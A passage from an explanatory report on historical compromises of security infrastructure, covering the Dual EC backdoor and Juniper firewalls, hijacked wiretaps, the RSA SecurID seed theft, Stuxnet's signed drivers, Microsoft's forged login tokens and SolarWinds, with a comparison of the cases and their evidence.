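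Gemalto confirmed in 2015 that it had used its secure transfer system with Pakistani phone companies at the time. This favours the first explanation, but Gemalto had an interest in the answer and could speak only for the cards it supplied. The company also said it had widely introduced the system before 2010 and that exceptions were rare.

The agency's documents partly support this. According to a footnote in the trial report, large SIM suppliers by then routinely used strong encryption products, such as PGP, when they exchanged key files with phone companies. GCHQ's *DAPINO GAMMA Gemalto Yuaawaa Wiki* (2015) mentions a Gemalto sales manager in Thailand who was sending PGP-encrypted files. GCHQ did not claim to have read them, but noted that he would be a good place to start if it became more interested in the area. With PGP, the sender encrypts a file so that only the holder of a particular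 private key can open it. An agency that cannot break the encryption has to get into the sender's or the recipient's computer, which takes more work for each target and carries a greater risk of discovery.

Strong encryption therefore probably worked against the low-effort, automatic method that GCHQ was testing. It did not keep the Pakistani keys secret, however, because GCHQ already had a store of keys from both companies. The report does not identify their source. They could date from before the companies improved their transfers, or GCHQ could have received them from a partner or generated them from a few other keys.

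An agency could also steal the keys after delivery. The slide about Gemalto's network lists phone companies' authentication servers, the computers that check each SIM card, as a source of keys. The Intercept mentions an earlier report that Australian intelligence had stolen about 1.8 million keys from an Indonesian phone company. Encrypting the file protects it only in transit, and the phone company has to keep a SIM card's key in its database for as long as the card is in use. A chip that generates its own device key, as OpenTitan's design allows, removes the need to send the key or store it in a database.

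## Juniper firewalls: a backdoor whose key was changed by someone else

A device that generates its own keys needs a good source of random numbers, because anyone who can predict the numbers can calculate the keys. In 2008 the American company Juniper Networks added a random number generator called Dual EC, which the NSA had designed, to its NetScreen firewalls. Dual EC can contain a backdoor, a hidden way in that works only for someone who knows a certain secret number. In 2012 intruders replaced a constant in Juniper's software with one of their own, presumably so that only they would know the secret number.

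### How the generator works

A computer's random number generator stretches a little physical randomness into a long supply of random-looking numbers. At each step, it calculates an output and then a new state from its secret internal state. The device uses some outputs as secret keys and sends others over the network unencrypted as nonces, numbers that mark each exchange as new. An attacker who could work back from a nonce to the state could predict the keys that follow.

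Dual EC calculates with points on an elliptic curve. These are pairs of numbers (x, y) that satisfy y² = x³ + ax + b, where a and b are fixed and every result is the remainder after division by a large prime. A rule for adding points combines any two into a third, and sP means the sum of s copies of the point P. A computer can find sP quickly even if s is 256 bits long, but nobody knows a practical way to recover s from P and sP.

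The standard specifies two points, P and Q. If s is the current state and x(·) means the x-coordinate of a point, then

output = x(sQ)

next state = x(sP)

The generator drops 16 of the output's 256 bits and releases the rest.

Suppose an attacker knows the number d for which P = dQ. They see one output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits. For the right one, they can use the curve's equation to calculate the whole point sQ. They then multiply it by d:

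d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The x-coordinate of sP is the next state, so the attacker can now run the generator forward exactly as the device does. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, tested this in 2007 with a Q for which they knew the secret number. They reported in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual Ec Prng* that 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state in every experiment.

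### Why nobody can see the backdoor

A suitable d always exists because the number of points on the curve is prime, but it provides a backdoor only if somebody knows it. A designer who wants a backdoor can choose a secret number k, publish Q = kP and easily calculate d from k. An honest designer can instead derive Q from a published phrase by a fixed procedure, so that nobody knows d. Both methods produce an ordinary-looking point. An outsider would have to find d from P and Q to tell them apart by calculation, and anyone who could do that could break elliptic-curve cryptography in general.

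The only useful evidence is therefore the history of how the constants were chosen. The curve that Dual EC normally uses, P-256, also came from the NSA with an unexplained starting number, or seed. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the seeds of this and related curves were "just timestamps". Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, explains that a standard random function produced them from a computer's clock time. He calculates that this left the NSA barely 30 bits of freedom, too little to hide a backdoor in the curve. The finding does not rule out a backdoor in Q, because the Dual EC standard gave no seed or other origin for it.

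### How Dual EC became a standard

*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reconstructs the history partly from emails that NIST released under freedom-of-information law. By 2003 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was far along with a standard for random number generators, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted had approved the draft. The United States objected to the whole document and supplied 153 pages of replacement text, which included Dual EC with the NSA's P and Q. ISO published a standard containing Dual EC in 2005.

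NIST was preparing its own version. In October 2004 John Kelsey, one of its cryptographers, asked a colleague on the project, Don Johnson, where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was "(in essence) the public key for some random private key". He wrote that Q could also have been generated in a way that left no such key, but that the NSA had rejected this and told him not to discuss it publicly.

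Ferguson told the American standards committee about the possible attack in 2005, according to Kelsey. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that existing devices already used them. NIST then added instructions for choosing other points, but advised against doing so and would certify only products that used the standard ones. Academic cryptographers also complained that Dual EC's output was measurably biased. Releasing far fewer bits per step would have stopped their attacks and also closed the backdoor. NIST did not make this change and published the standard in June 2006.

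Shumow and Ferguson presented the problem in August 2007. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor and did not know whether the designer knew d. They suggested dropping more bits and giving each generator its own random Q. NIST kept the algorithm and wrote to Schneier that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, though, as explained above, the constants could not have provided any.

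In September 2013 the New York Times reported on classified NSA memos from the Snowden files that appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. In one of them the agency called the effort to get the standard adopted "a challenge in finesse". That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default generator in RSA's BSAFE software. The deal helps explain why anyone used a generator that was thousands of times slower than its rivals.

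Richard George, a former NSA technical director, offered an innocent explanation in 2014. He said the agency wanted Dual EC for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so slow, and that anyone who did could supply their own constants. Both claims are hard to accept, because the agency had no reason to pay RSA to make Dual EC the default if it expected nobody else to use it, and customers who needed certified products could not change the constants. The NSA's director of research later called the agency's failure to drop its support after 2007 "regrettable", according to *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy* (2020), but that is not an admission that anyone at the agency knew d.

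Within days of the New York Times report, NIST (2013) advised everyone to stop using Dual EC. It withdrew its support for the algorithm in 2014, and the next year NIST (2015) announced a revised standard that no longer included it.

### The flaw in Juniper's firewalls

NetScreen firewalls also encrypt virtual private networks (VPNs), which connect offices over the internet. Juniper appeared to have taken two precautions with Dual EC. It used its own Q instead of the NSA's, and it fed the output into a second generator, X9.31, so that no attacker would see Dual EC's numbers directly. The company cited both precautions in October 2013 to reassure customers.

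Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) found in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* that neither precaution worked as described. They reverse-engineered dozens of versions of ScreenOS, the firewalls' operating system, and traced the problem to version 6.2, which Juniper released in October 2008.

The second generator was supposed to fill a 32-byte block, eight bytes at a time, and stop when a counter passed 31. But another part of the program used the same counter and left it at 32, so the second generator stopped before producing any output. The firewall then used the raw Dual EC output that the previous step had left in the block. Several experienced researchers who suspected a bug in this code read it without seeing the mistake.

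Other changes in the same version made the flaw easier to exploit.

| Change in ScreenOS 6.2 | Consequence for an eavesdropper who knows d |
|---|---|
| Dual EC supplies the starting values for X9.31 | The state becomes predictable from Dual EC's output |
| The firewall renews those values at every call, previously every 10,000 calls | Dual EC runs every time |
| Two routines share a counter and an output block | Raw Dual EC output leaves the generator |
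| Nonces grow from 20 to 32 bytes | Each nonce reveals enough output, since an attack needs about 26 bytes |
| The firewall prepares nonces in advance | The nonce often comes before the secret key, so one recorded connection can be enough |

An eavesdropper with d could record the nonce at the start of a connection, calculate the generator's state, predict the firewall's secret key for that connection and decrypt what followed. Checkoway and colleagues demonstrated this on a firewall they had bought. They did not know the d for Juniper's Q, so they installed their own Q, set up three kinds of VPN and decrypted a connection on each from its recorded traffic alone. Some settings would have kept a connection secure, such as a strong password shared in advance by both ends with the older of the two VPN protocols.

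The first four changes were all necessary for the attack, so an accident seems improbable. But the researchers had only the finished software to study, and each change also has an ordinary explanation. Preparing nonces in advance makes connections faster, and reusing a counter is a common programming error. As far as the researchers know, Juniper's own engineers made the changes. The company has never explained how it chose its Q, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone knew the matching d.

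The certification laboratory did not notice the problem either. It approved ScreenOS on the basis of X9.31, the generator that never ran.

### The replacement of Q

Before August 2012, someone altered Juniper's source code. They needed to change only the x-coordinate of Q and the expected answer in a self-test that would otherwise have failed. Juniper then distributed the altered software in its official releases. Its 2013 statement that the firewalls used points it had generated itself was wrong, because they had been using the intruders' Q for more than a year.

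No test of the firewall's output could have revealed the change, because numbers made with the new Q look just as random as numbers made with the old one. To find it, a reviewer had to compare Q in the code with an earlier copy and know that the difference mattered.

Someone also added a master password that gave full control of the firewall. It first appeared in a version released in April 2013.

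On 17 December 2015 Juniper's chief information officer, Bob Worrall, disclosed in *Important Announcement about ScreenOS®* (2015) that an internal review had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS. Juniper said it knew of no case in which anyone had used it. This was little comfort, because an eavesdropper could decrypt VPN traffic just by listening, and according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Juniper ScreenOS contains multiple vulnerabilities* (2015) there is no way to detect whether someone did.

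Juniper's first repair put the old Q back and left Dual EC in place, two years after NIST had advised against using it. The company did not promise to remove Dual EC until the press had covered the researchers' results.

### Who was responsible

The firmware shows what changed and roughly when, but not who changed it. Sixteen members of Congress questioned the company in June 2020, according to *Wyden, Lee, Booker and 13 House Members Question Juniper Networks*, published by Senator Ron Wyden's office. In its reply, Juniper Networks (2020) blamed a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" without naming the country.

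Bloomberg News' *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) names the hackers as APT 5, a group linked to the Chinese government. Outsiders cannot check Bloomberg's sources, which were two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. By this account, the hackers stole the source code from an engineer's computer in 2012, then returned and altered it on the server where Juniper prepared new releases. Juniper noticed a break-in that year but took it for ordinary theft of trade secrets. China's foreign ministry objected to "arbitrary labeling" without conclusive evidence.

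Bloomberg's sources say the second backdoor was added in 2014, but the master password was already in the release of April 2013. The sources may have misremembered or meant a different break-in. This discrepancy calls for some caution about the rest of the chronology, but is hardly a reason to reject the attribution.

A former senior intelligence official and three Juniper employees told Bloomberg that Juniper had adopted Dual EC, despite some of its engineers' concerns, because the Pentagon required it for certain contracts. The Pentagon would not discuss the matter. The NSA told Wyden's staff in 2018 that it had written a "lessons learned" report, but later said it could not find the report.

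### Could only the owner use it?

NSA staff call a weakness NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", if they expect no other country to be able to exploit it. Dual EC fits this description much better than Crypto AG's rigged ciphers, which anyone who discovered the flaw could break. Cryptographers have understood Dual EC's backdoor since 2007, but they still cannot use it with NIST's constants. When Bernstein and colleagues helped test the attack on ordinary web encryption, they too had to substitute their own Q.

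Juniper's intruders avoided this problem by replacing Q, which works like a lock whose key is d. If someone had the old key, it stopped working on every firewall that received the new software. The new key worked on all of them, including those of the US government, a major Juniper customer.

Dual EC gave the hackers a better backdoor to exploit once they were inside Juniper's systems, though it may well have played no part in how they got in. Juniper told Congress that Dual EC had neither caused nor aided the intrusion. Defenders of such backdoors could also argue that intruders who can rewrite a product's source code can plant a backdoor in anything. The master password supports this argument, since it had nothing to do with Dual EC and also went unnoticed for more than two and a half years. But a login with the master password left a small record that the hacker had to delete, while the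 new Q left no trace on the firewall. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* points out that building a comparable weakness into a product without such a backdoor would normally take extensive changes, which a reviewer would be more likely to notice.

How much the case damages the idea of NOBUS depends on whether the NSA or anyone else had the d for Juniper's first Q, which remains unknown. If someone did, the intruders took over a working backdoor from its owner. If nobody did, the firewalls had no usable backdoor before 2012, and the intruders completed one from existing parts. In either case, a design that was supposed to serve at most one party ended up serving another.

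### Hijacked wiretaps in Greece and the United States

Intruders have also exploited openly acknowledged access functions. Many countries require telephone companies to be able to tap calls when a court or prosecutor orders it, so manufacturers build wiretapping functions into telephone exchanges.

In 2004, around the time of the Athens Olympics, someone secretly installed software in the Ericsson exchanges of Vodafone Greece. The exchanges had a built-in wiretapping function, but Vodafone had not bought the separate system for ordering taps and keeping records of them. The intruders' software switched the function on directly and sent copies of calls to a set of prepaid mobile phones. The intruders listened to about 100 people, including Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis. The operation was discovered in March 2005, after a fault with text messages led Ericsson's engineers to examine the exchanges.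 Greek investigators later suspected American intelligence, but no court has established who was responsible.

The American case is less clear. In late 2024 US officials announced that hackers linked to the Chinese government, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several American telephone companies. The hackers stole call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people in government and politics, and copied information that was subject to court-ordered surveillance requests. China denied involvement. A list of wiretap targets can show a foreign intelligence service which of its agents the Americans have discovered. The officials did not say that the hackers had used the wiretap function itself to listen to calls, so the public evidence for a takeover like the one in Athens is weaker than the evidence for a break-in to surveillance records.

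### Hidden weaknesses and disclosed controls

Telephone companies and their regulators knew about the wiretap functions, and intruders exploited them anyway, so disclosure alone is not enough to prevent misuse. But it does allow precautions that the owner of a hidden backdoor cannot take without revealing it.

A vendor's signing key gives it great power over devices it has already sold, but customers know that the key exists. The vendor can publish the matching public key so that anyone can check that a device still contains it. It can keep the private key in a hardware security module, record every use, and let outside auditors inspect these arrangements. If someone steals the key, the vendor can disclose the theft and replace the key. If Juniper had published its Q and explained how it chose the value, a customer could have compared that value with the one in the 2012 release and found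 the intrusion three years earlier.

People can also refuse a function they know about. In 1993 the US government openly proposed the Clipper encryption chip, for which it would hold spare keys. Computer scientists objected that outsiders might exploit the arrangement, and the plan failed. Nobody could argue about Dual EC in this way before it became a standard, because NIST's document did not mention what the person who chose P and Q might be able to do.

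A secure key protects a disclosed function only if intruders cannot bypass the check that uses the key. In Athens, intruders switched on the wiretaps without authorisation, and at Juniper they replaced the constant that determined which key would work. A vendor can make such a substitution harder by keeping its public key in read-only memory. This does not restrain the key's rightful owner, so critics of shut-off functions in AI chips call them kill switches even when the vendor discloses them.

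## RSA, Stuxnet and Microsoft: theft of vendors' master secrets

Intruders may be able to steal a vendor's private key even when the matching public key is in read-only memory and cannot be replaced the way they replaced Juniper's constant. Attackers misused vendors' signing keys against Iran's nuclear programme in 2010 and against American officials' email in 2023. In 2011 intruders stole another kind of master secret, a database of device keys, from RSA, the security company that had made Dual EC its default generator.

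### The seeds of RSA's login tokens

RSA sold SecurID tokens, small fobs that display a six-digit code and change it about once a minute. Each token contains a secret number called a seed and calculates the code from the seed and the time:

code = f(seed, time)

The customer's login server has a copy of the seed and checks the code by doing the same calculation, much as a phone company checks a SIM card.

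Someone who copies the seed can calculate the code for any minute without touching the token, so the token's tamper resistance no longer matters. The thief still needs to know whose token the seed belongs to, along with that person's username and any password or PIN. *The RSA SecurID Problem* (2011) explains that users normally combined the code with a PIN, so a stolen seed removed one of two protections.

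RSA generated the seeds and sent them to customers, encrypted, on a CD. It also kept copies on a server called the "seed warehouse" in case a customer lost theirs. The fullest account of the theft is WIRED's *The Full Story of the Stunning RSA Hack Can Finally Be Told*, which draws on interviews with former employees after their ten-year nondisclosure agreements expired. Executives said that the manufacturing network was air-gapped, with no connection to any computer on the internet. But according to Todd Leetham, an analyst who investigated the break-in, one server on RSA's ordinary network could reach the warehouse through a firewall and fetched a batch of seeds every 15 minutes for the CDs.

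In early March 2011 an RSA employee in Australia opened a spreadsheet attached to an email with the subject "2011 Recruitment plan". The file installed common spyware through a previously unknown flaw in Adobe Flash. The intruders then collected passwords from one computer after another until they controlled the server that could reach the seed warehouse. They sent the warehouse thousands of requests a second and spent nine hours copying seeds.

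Few companies catch a break-in as quickly as RSA did. An administrator noticed a login from a computer the account's owner did not normally use, and within days the security team was only a minute or two behind the intruders. Leetham traced the seeds to a rented server, found its password in RSA's logs and tried to delete the copied file, but the thieves had removed it moments earlier.

### Lockheed Martin and the replacement of the tokens

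Engineers pulled out network cables to stop further theft, cutting off the factory, the ordering system and the company's website. On 17 March RSA told customers in an open letter that it was confident the stolen information did not allow a "successful direct attack" on them. The claim was defensible, since a thief would also need other information, but RSA did not say in the letter that the seeds had probably been stolen. Nearly 90 employees spent weeks phoning customers and advising them to add or lengthen PINs. The head of RSA's parent company suggested replacing all 40 million or so tokens at once, but RSA had far fewer than that, and the break-in had forced it to stop making them.

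In May, intruders attacked the network of the American defence contractor Lockheed Martin. On 6 June RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, confirmed that they had used information from the March theft. eWeek's *RSA Will Replace SecurID Tokens in Response to Lockheed Martin Attack* (2011) quotes him as saying the company was ready to provide replacement tokens to "virtually every customer we have". An industry analyst estimated that replacing every token would cost $52 million, or about $1.30 each. The estimate covers the tokens, shipping and support, but apparently not the time customers spent handing them out. The Pentagon replaced every RSA token it used.

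How often the thieves used the seeds is still in dispute. Coviello (2011) told Congress that October, in *Written Testimony*, that he knew of one case in which stolen information had reportedly played a part, and that the victim had called the attack unsuccessful. General Keith Alexander, then director of the NSA, told the Senate in March 2012 that intruders had breached "some" users outside the Defense Department soon after the theft, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top national security official pins RSA breach on China*. News reports named two other contractors, L-3 and Northrop Grumman, but did not establish how far the intruders got.

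Ten years later Coviello told WIRED that he did not think the attack on Lockheed had anything to do with RSA. He and other former executives argued that nobody had proved the thieves got a complete, unencrypted list of seeds or the records that matched seeds to customers. An unnamed source at Lockheed disagreed, saying the company had watched the intruders enter codes for employees who still had their tokens, and keep entering codes from those tokens after Lockheed had replaced them. The source's account is more convincing, because intruders who had merely tricked employees into revealing a code could have used it for only about a minute and could not have produced more codes from the old tokens.

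Alexander publicly blamed China for the theft, according to Breaking Defense's *China Attacked Internet Security Company RSA* (2012). The identity of the Chinese group responsible is less certain. A later investigation by the security company Mandiant and the New York Times counted RSA among the targets of a Chinese army unit, but security companies have also linked the theft to the group that later forged Microsoft's login tokens. Both could be right, since several RSA executives believed at least two groups had been in their network at the same time.

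### Stuxnet's signed drivers

Stuxnet was a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme by reprogramming industrial controllers. Packet Storm's *Attackers Stole Certificate From Foxconn to Hack Kaspersky With Duqu 2.0* describes it as "likely" the joint work of American and Israeli teams, though neither government has acknowledged it. The worm hid on Windows computers using drivers, programs that run deep inside the operating system and normally control hardware. Some of these drivers carried valid signatures from Realtek and JMicron, two Taiwanese chip companies.

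Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, a technical analysis by the American antivirus company, gives the main dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2009 | Earliest known version, with unsigned drivers |
| 25 January 2010 | Attackers sign a driver as Realtek |
| 17 June 2010 | The antivirus company VirusBlokAda reports the worm |
| 16 July 2010 | Verisign, which issued the certificates, revokes Realtek's |
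| 17 July 2010 | The antivirus company ESET finds a driver signed as JMicron |
| 22 July 2010 | Verisign revokes JMicron's certificate |

A valid signature proves only that nobody has changed the file since someone signed it with the company's private key, not that the company approved the file or that it is harmless. According to ESET's *Why steal digital certificates* (2010), Windows Vista warned users before it installed an unsigned driver, and Windows 7 required a signature. With Realtek's signature, the driver installed without a warning, and anyone who looked at the certificate saw a well-known company's name.

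The signature was less important to Stuxnet's success than its fame suggests. The worm spread for months with unsigned drivers, and in one case infected its first computer 12 hours after the attackers finished building it. The March 2010 version caused 69 percent of the infections that Symantec could trace, but it also exploited another Windows flaw, so the signature may have contributed little to that version's wider spread.

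Nobody has publicly established how the attackers got the signatures. ESET's *A few facts about Win32/Stuxnet CVE-2010-2568* (2010) reports that JMicron had used the same certificate for its own disk-controller drivers, which rules out the attackers having bought a separate certificate in JMicron's name. ESET concluded that the attackers had stolen the certificate, by which it meant the private key as well, since the certificate itself is public. But the evidence does not show that a copy of the key ever left JMicron. ESET pointed out that an attacker with access to a company's signing computer could sign files there, and Stuxnet needed very few signatures.

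The antivirus companies offered several guesses:

- Symantec suggested that someone might have physically entered both companies, which were close to each other. ESET thought that their offices in the same industrial park made an inside job more likely.
- Kaspersky's *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions* mentions an insider and also spyware that steals certificates. ESET doubted the second explanation because the best-known spyware of this kind was probably after website certificates.
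- F-Secure, a Finnish company, speculated about a network intrusion like Operation Aurora, the 2009 attacks from China on Google and other companies.

The argument from location weakened in 2011, when researchers found Duqu, spyware closely related to Stuxnet, with a driver signed as C-Media, an audio chip company in Taipei. A later version was signed as the electronics manufacturer Foxconn. If the same people or their partners were responsible, they could evidently get signatures from companies outside that industrial park.

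Revocation did little to stop the worm. Kaspersky at first thought it would not be feasible to revoke the certificate of such a large manufacturer, because an enormous amount of its software would become unusable. Verisign revoked it anyway. Windows still accepted files that were already signed, so Realtek's existing drivers continued to work and Stuxnet's drivers continued to load without a warning. Revocation only prevented the attackers from signing more files. Users had to rely on antivirus software to detect the worm and on Microsoft to fix the flaws through which it spread, and Microsoft's fixes took until at least September.

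### Forged login tokens at Microsoft

In May and June 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the American ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The best source is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, a panel of government officials and private experts, questioned Microsoft, its competitors and several victims.

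The intruders forged login tokens, which are signed digital passes unrelated to RSA's fobs. When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, an identity system checks the password and issues a token. The mail server then checks the token's signature instead of requiring the password again. Anyone with the signing key can make a token for any account the key covers, without a password or fob. Storm-0558 had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016.

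That key should have worked only for consumer accounts such as Hotmail. Microsoft has a separate system for companies and governments, with its own keys, but customers had asked for one list of both systems' public keys. Microsoft provided it without adequately updating the software that checked tokens, so some applications did not distinguish between the two kinds of key. The mail server therefore accepted a token signed with the consumer key for a State Department mailbox. With the key and this flaw, Storm-0558 could open essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations.

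### The key that should have expired

Companies limit the damage from a stolen signing key through rotation, regularly replacing the key and no longer accepting the old one. Microsoft had automated rotation for its business customers' keys, but employees still rotated the consumer keys by hand, and not often. After a manual rotation led to a major outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped rotating the consumer keys altogether. It had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021 but postponed this. The responsible teams received no automatic alerts about the key's age.

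The delay in retiring the key may have made the operation possible. Storm-0558's only other known intrusion into Microsoft's network lasted from April to August 2021, and Microsoft suspects that the group obtained the key as a result. If so, a key retired on schedule would already have been useless when the group broke in. Even if the group stole it earlier, retirement would have prevented its use in 2023. Microsoft's fear of another outage was reasonable, but it was a reason to finish the automatic system rather than leave a seven-year-old key in service.

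### How a customer noticed

The State Department discovered the intrusion on 15 June 2023. Its security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alert when an unusual application read a mailbox. The rule had produced false alarms before, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft the next day.

The department could write the rule only because it paid for a premium licence that included a log of access to each email. Few if any of the other victims had that licence. The Commerce Department learned of the intrusion from Microsoft a week later and could not get a full record of it because nobody had collected the detailed log for its accounts. Even customers with the log seldom analysed it closely.

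The valid signatures also misled the investigators. Microsoft first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or broken into individual devices. On its advice, British officials spent two days collecting victims' devices, especially iPhones and iPads, to look for stolen tokens. Microsoft did not realise until 26 June that its identity system had never issued the intruders' tokens. Its mail servers could have rejected them immediately by checking each token against a record of those issued, as Google does where possible.

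### Recovery without an explanation

Microsoft needed only days to disable the key, because it owned the servers that accepted it. Between 24 June and 3 July it revoked the key, cleared stored copies of login data, repaired the flaw and replaced its other signing keys. RSA had to manufacture and ship new tokens. Revoking the key also helped Microsoft's investigation, because the company no longer signed anything with it and could treat every further use as an attack. The intruders tried the revoked key and then turned to phishing, sending deceptive messages to get people's passwords.

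Telling the victims proved harder, because some took Microsoft's warnings for spam. Congressman Bacon thought the email asking him to change his password looked fraudulent. The FBI told him what had happened a month later.

Microsoft never established how the thieves got the key. It investigated 46 hypotheses, including an insider who copied the key when Microsoft created it and a quantum computer that could break public-key cryptography. In September 2023 it said the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, an automatic record of a system's memory. By this account, the dump accidentally included the key when a signing system crashed in April 2021. Employees then reportedly moved the file to a less protected network, where Storm-0558 could have reached it through an engineer's stolen account.

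Soon afterwards Microsoft realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key. It admitted this to the board in November but did not correct its public statement until March 2024, after repeated questions. Its leading hypothesis was still that an operational error had let the key out of the secure system and that the intruders had found it through the engineer's account. Some circumstantial evidence supports this. During the 2021 intrusion the group had looked for documents about Microsoft's identity systems, and it got in through an engineer from a newly acquired company, whose computer it had probably compromised before the purchase. But Microsoft has no logs that show the theft. In April 2025, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) still described improvements against the methods "we suspect the actor used".

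Because Microsoft could not explain how the key was stolen, it could not be sure that it had closed the hole or that the thieves had taken only one key. The Cyber Safety Review Board therefore considered the theft far more serious than one the company could explain. The board called the intrusion preventable and blamed a "cascade" of errors at Microsoft. It recommended that cloud companies keep records of access to a signing key for as long as the key is in use and at least two years afterwards.

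The attribution to China is strong but not certain. The board describes Storm-0558 as "assessed to be affiliated with" the Chinese state, and Microsoft calls it a China-based group whose methods fit espionage. The victims support the attribution, since many worked on relations with China and some were preparing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing. Google linked Operation Aurora and the RSA theft to at least one entity tied to the group. If Google is right, people connected with the group had been interested in other companies' login secrets for well over a decade.

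### SolarWinds: a valid signature without a stolen key

The American company SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that organisations use to manage their computer networks. In 2020 Russian intelligence got malicious code into Orion's official updates without stealing the company's signing key. The intruders had placed a program on the server that turned Orion's source code into finished software. When SolarWinds began to build a new version, this program swapped one source file for an altered copy, then put the original back afterwards. SolarWinds signed the resulting software as usual.

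Customers who checked the update's signature correctly concluded that it came from SolarWinds. As many as 18,000 organisations used the affected software, according to WIRED, and the Russian foreign intelligence service, the SVR, got deep into at least nine US federal agencies. The security company FireEye discovered the operation in December 2020 while investigating a break-in to its own network. In April 2021 the US government attributed the operation to the SVR and said its intelligence agencies had high confidence in this. Russia denied involvement.

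The Juniper intruders had used the same route when they changed a constant in the source code and let the company distribute the change. Misusing a vendor's signing process this way has disadvantages compared with stealing the key. The intruders must keep access to the vendor's systems and fit their code into a product that still works. Unless they can alter a release for a single customer, the malicious code reaches many people who might find it. The vendor also has a copy that investigators can examine later.

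A thief with a copied key can work anywhere, choose each target separately and leave no record at the vendor. But the vendor can make the copied key useless by revoking it, at least on devices that enforce the revocation. Revocation alone does not help if an intruder still controls the vendor's build system, because the intruder can tamper with the next release before the vendor signs it with the new key.

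### What a hardware security module can prevent

A hardware security module, which signs with a key without releasing it, would have helped most against the Microsoft theft. If Microsoft had created the 2016 key in such a device and kept it there, the signing system could not have written the key to a crash dump, and the attackers could not have used an engineer's account to get a copy. Moving a key into a module later protects it only from then on, because someone may already have copied it.

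A module cannot distinguish a legitimate signing request from a malicious one. An intruder who controls the computer that sends the requests can get the module to sign a forged token or a malicious driver. If Stuxnet's developers worked from the companies' own signing computers, a module would not necessarily have stopped them. A module would also have made no difference at SolarWinds, which itself submitted the altered software for signing.

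Even so, an intruder who can only send requests is in a weaker position than one with a copy of the key. They can no longer sign once the vendor shuts them out, and the module can record each request. The record is most useful where signatures are rare. A chip company that signs a few drivers a month might notice an extra signature, but an identity service that issues tokens to millions of people cannot have an employee check each request.

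Modules also offer little protection for secrets that have to leave them. RSA had to send seeds to its customers, so its warehouse had to release them on request, and the thieves exploited that connection. Because they wanted the whole database, a limit on the number of seeds released per hour could have slowed them enough for the security team to catch up. An intruder who wanted only a single defence contractor's seeds might have stayed below the limit.

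The board accepted that traditional modules may not be practical for the largest services, and recommended isolated key storage that releases keys as rarely as possible. Microsoft has since moved its token-signing keys into hardware modules with automatic rotation. It has also been moving the programs that use the keys into confidential virtual machines, which protect a program's memory from other software on the same server. By late 2025 it had moved about 95 percent of the machines that sign tokens for business customers, according to its *Secure Future Initiative what's new*. The virtual machines protect the software that decides what to sign, but they cannot help if that software accepts a false request.

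## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The operations range in scale from sixteen bugged typewriters to a stolen key that could open almost any mailbox on Microsoft's email service. Time undetected in the table runs from the first known use of the method until the victims or the public learned of it. The table omits the Supermicro story because nobody has produced an altered board.

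| Case | Point of attack | What it exposed | Time undetected | How it came to light | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embassy typewriters | Shipping, probably | 16 typewriters | About 8 years | An ally's warning, then an NSA search | Official history |
| Crypto AG | Ownership of the maker | Machines in about 62 target countries | About 50 years, though some customers found flaws sooner | Leak to journalists | Leaked official histories, official inquiry |
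| NSA's intercepted shipments | Shipping | Unknown number of routers and servers | At least 4 years | Snowden leak | Leaked documents |
| SIM keys | Key transfer | 106,329 keys in one trial, more from other sources | About 5 years | Snowden leak | Leaked documents |
| Juniper | Vendor's source code | Every firewall running the altered releases | More than 3 years | Vendor's own review | Technical analysis, press reports |
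| RSA | Vendor's key storage | Up to 40 million login tokens | Days | Vendor's own administrator | Press interviews, testimony |
| Stuxnet's signatures | Vendors' signing keys or signing computers | Windows computers that trusted the signatures | Nearly 5 months | An antivirus company | Technical analysis |
| Microsoft | Vendor's signing key | Almost any Exchange Online account | About 6 weeks of use, perhaps 2 years after the theft | A customer's alert | Official inquiry |
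| SolarWinds | Vendor's build server | Up to 18,000 organisations | Months | A customer investigating its own break-in | Government statements, press reports |

### How far to trust the evidence

The strongest evidence is the kind outsiders can check. Anyone with the right firmware can find the replaced constant in Juniper's software, and anyone with a sample of Stuxnet can check Realtek's signature. Such evidence shows what the attackers did and roughly when, but rarely who they were.

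Official inquiries come next, because investigators can question reluctant witnesses and compare their answers with the files. But investigators cannrecover records that no longer exist. Microsoft had no logs of the theft of its key. Swiss intelligence destroyed correspondence with foreign services between 2011 and 2014 that it should have kept, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG*.

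Leaked documents are useful because agencies wrote them for their own staff and had no reason to mislead the public. But the staff who wrote them had reason to impress their superiors, so the documents are most convincing where they record failures, as GCHQ's report on its SIM-key trial does. Official histories can have the same bias, and the agency also decides what to publish in them.

Agencies have sometimes removed evidence before historians could examine it. In 1982 a CIA officer posing as a historian spent several days going through Boris Hagelin's papers at Crypto AG. The Daily Herald article says he sent the incriminating ones to CIA headquarters.

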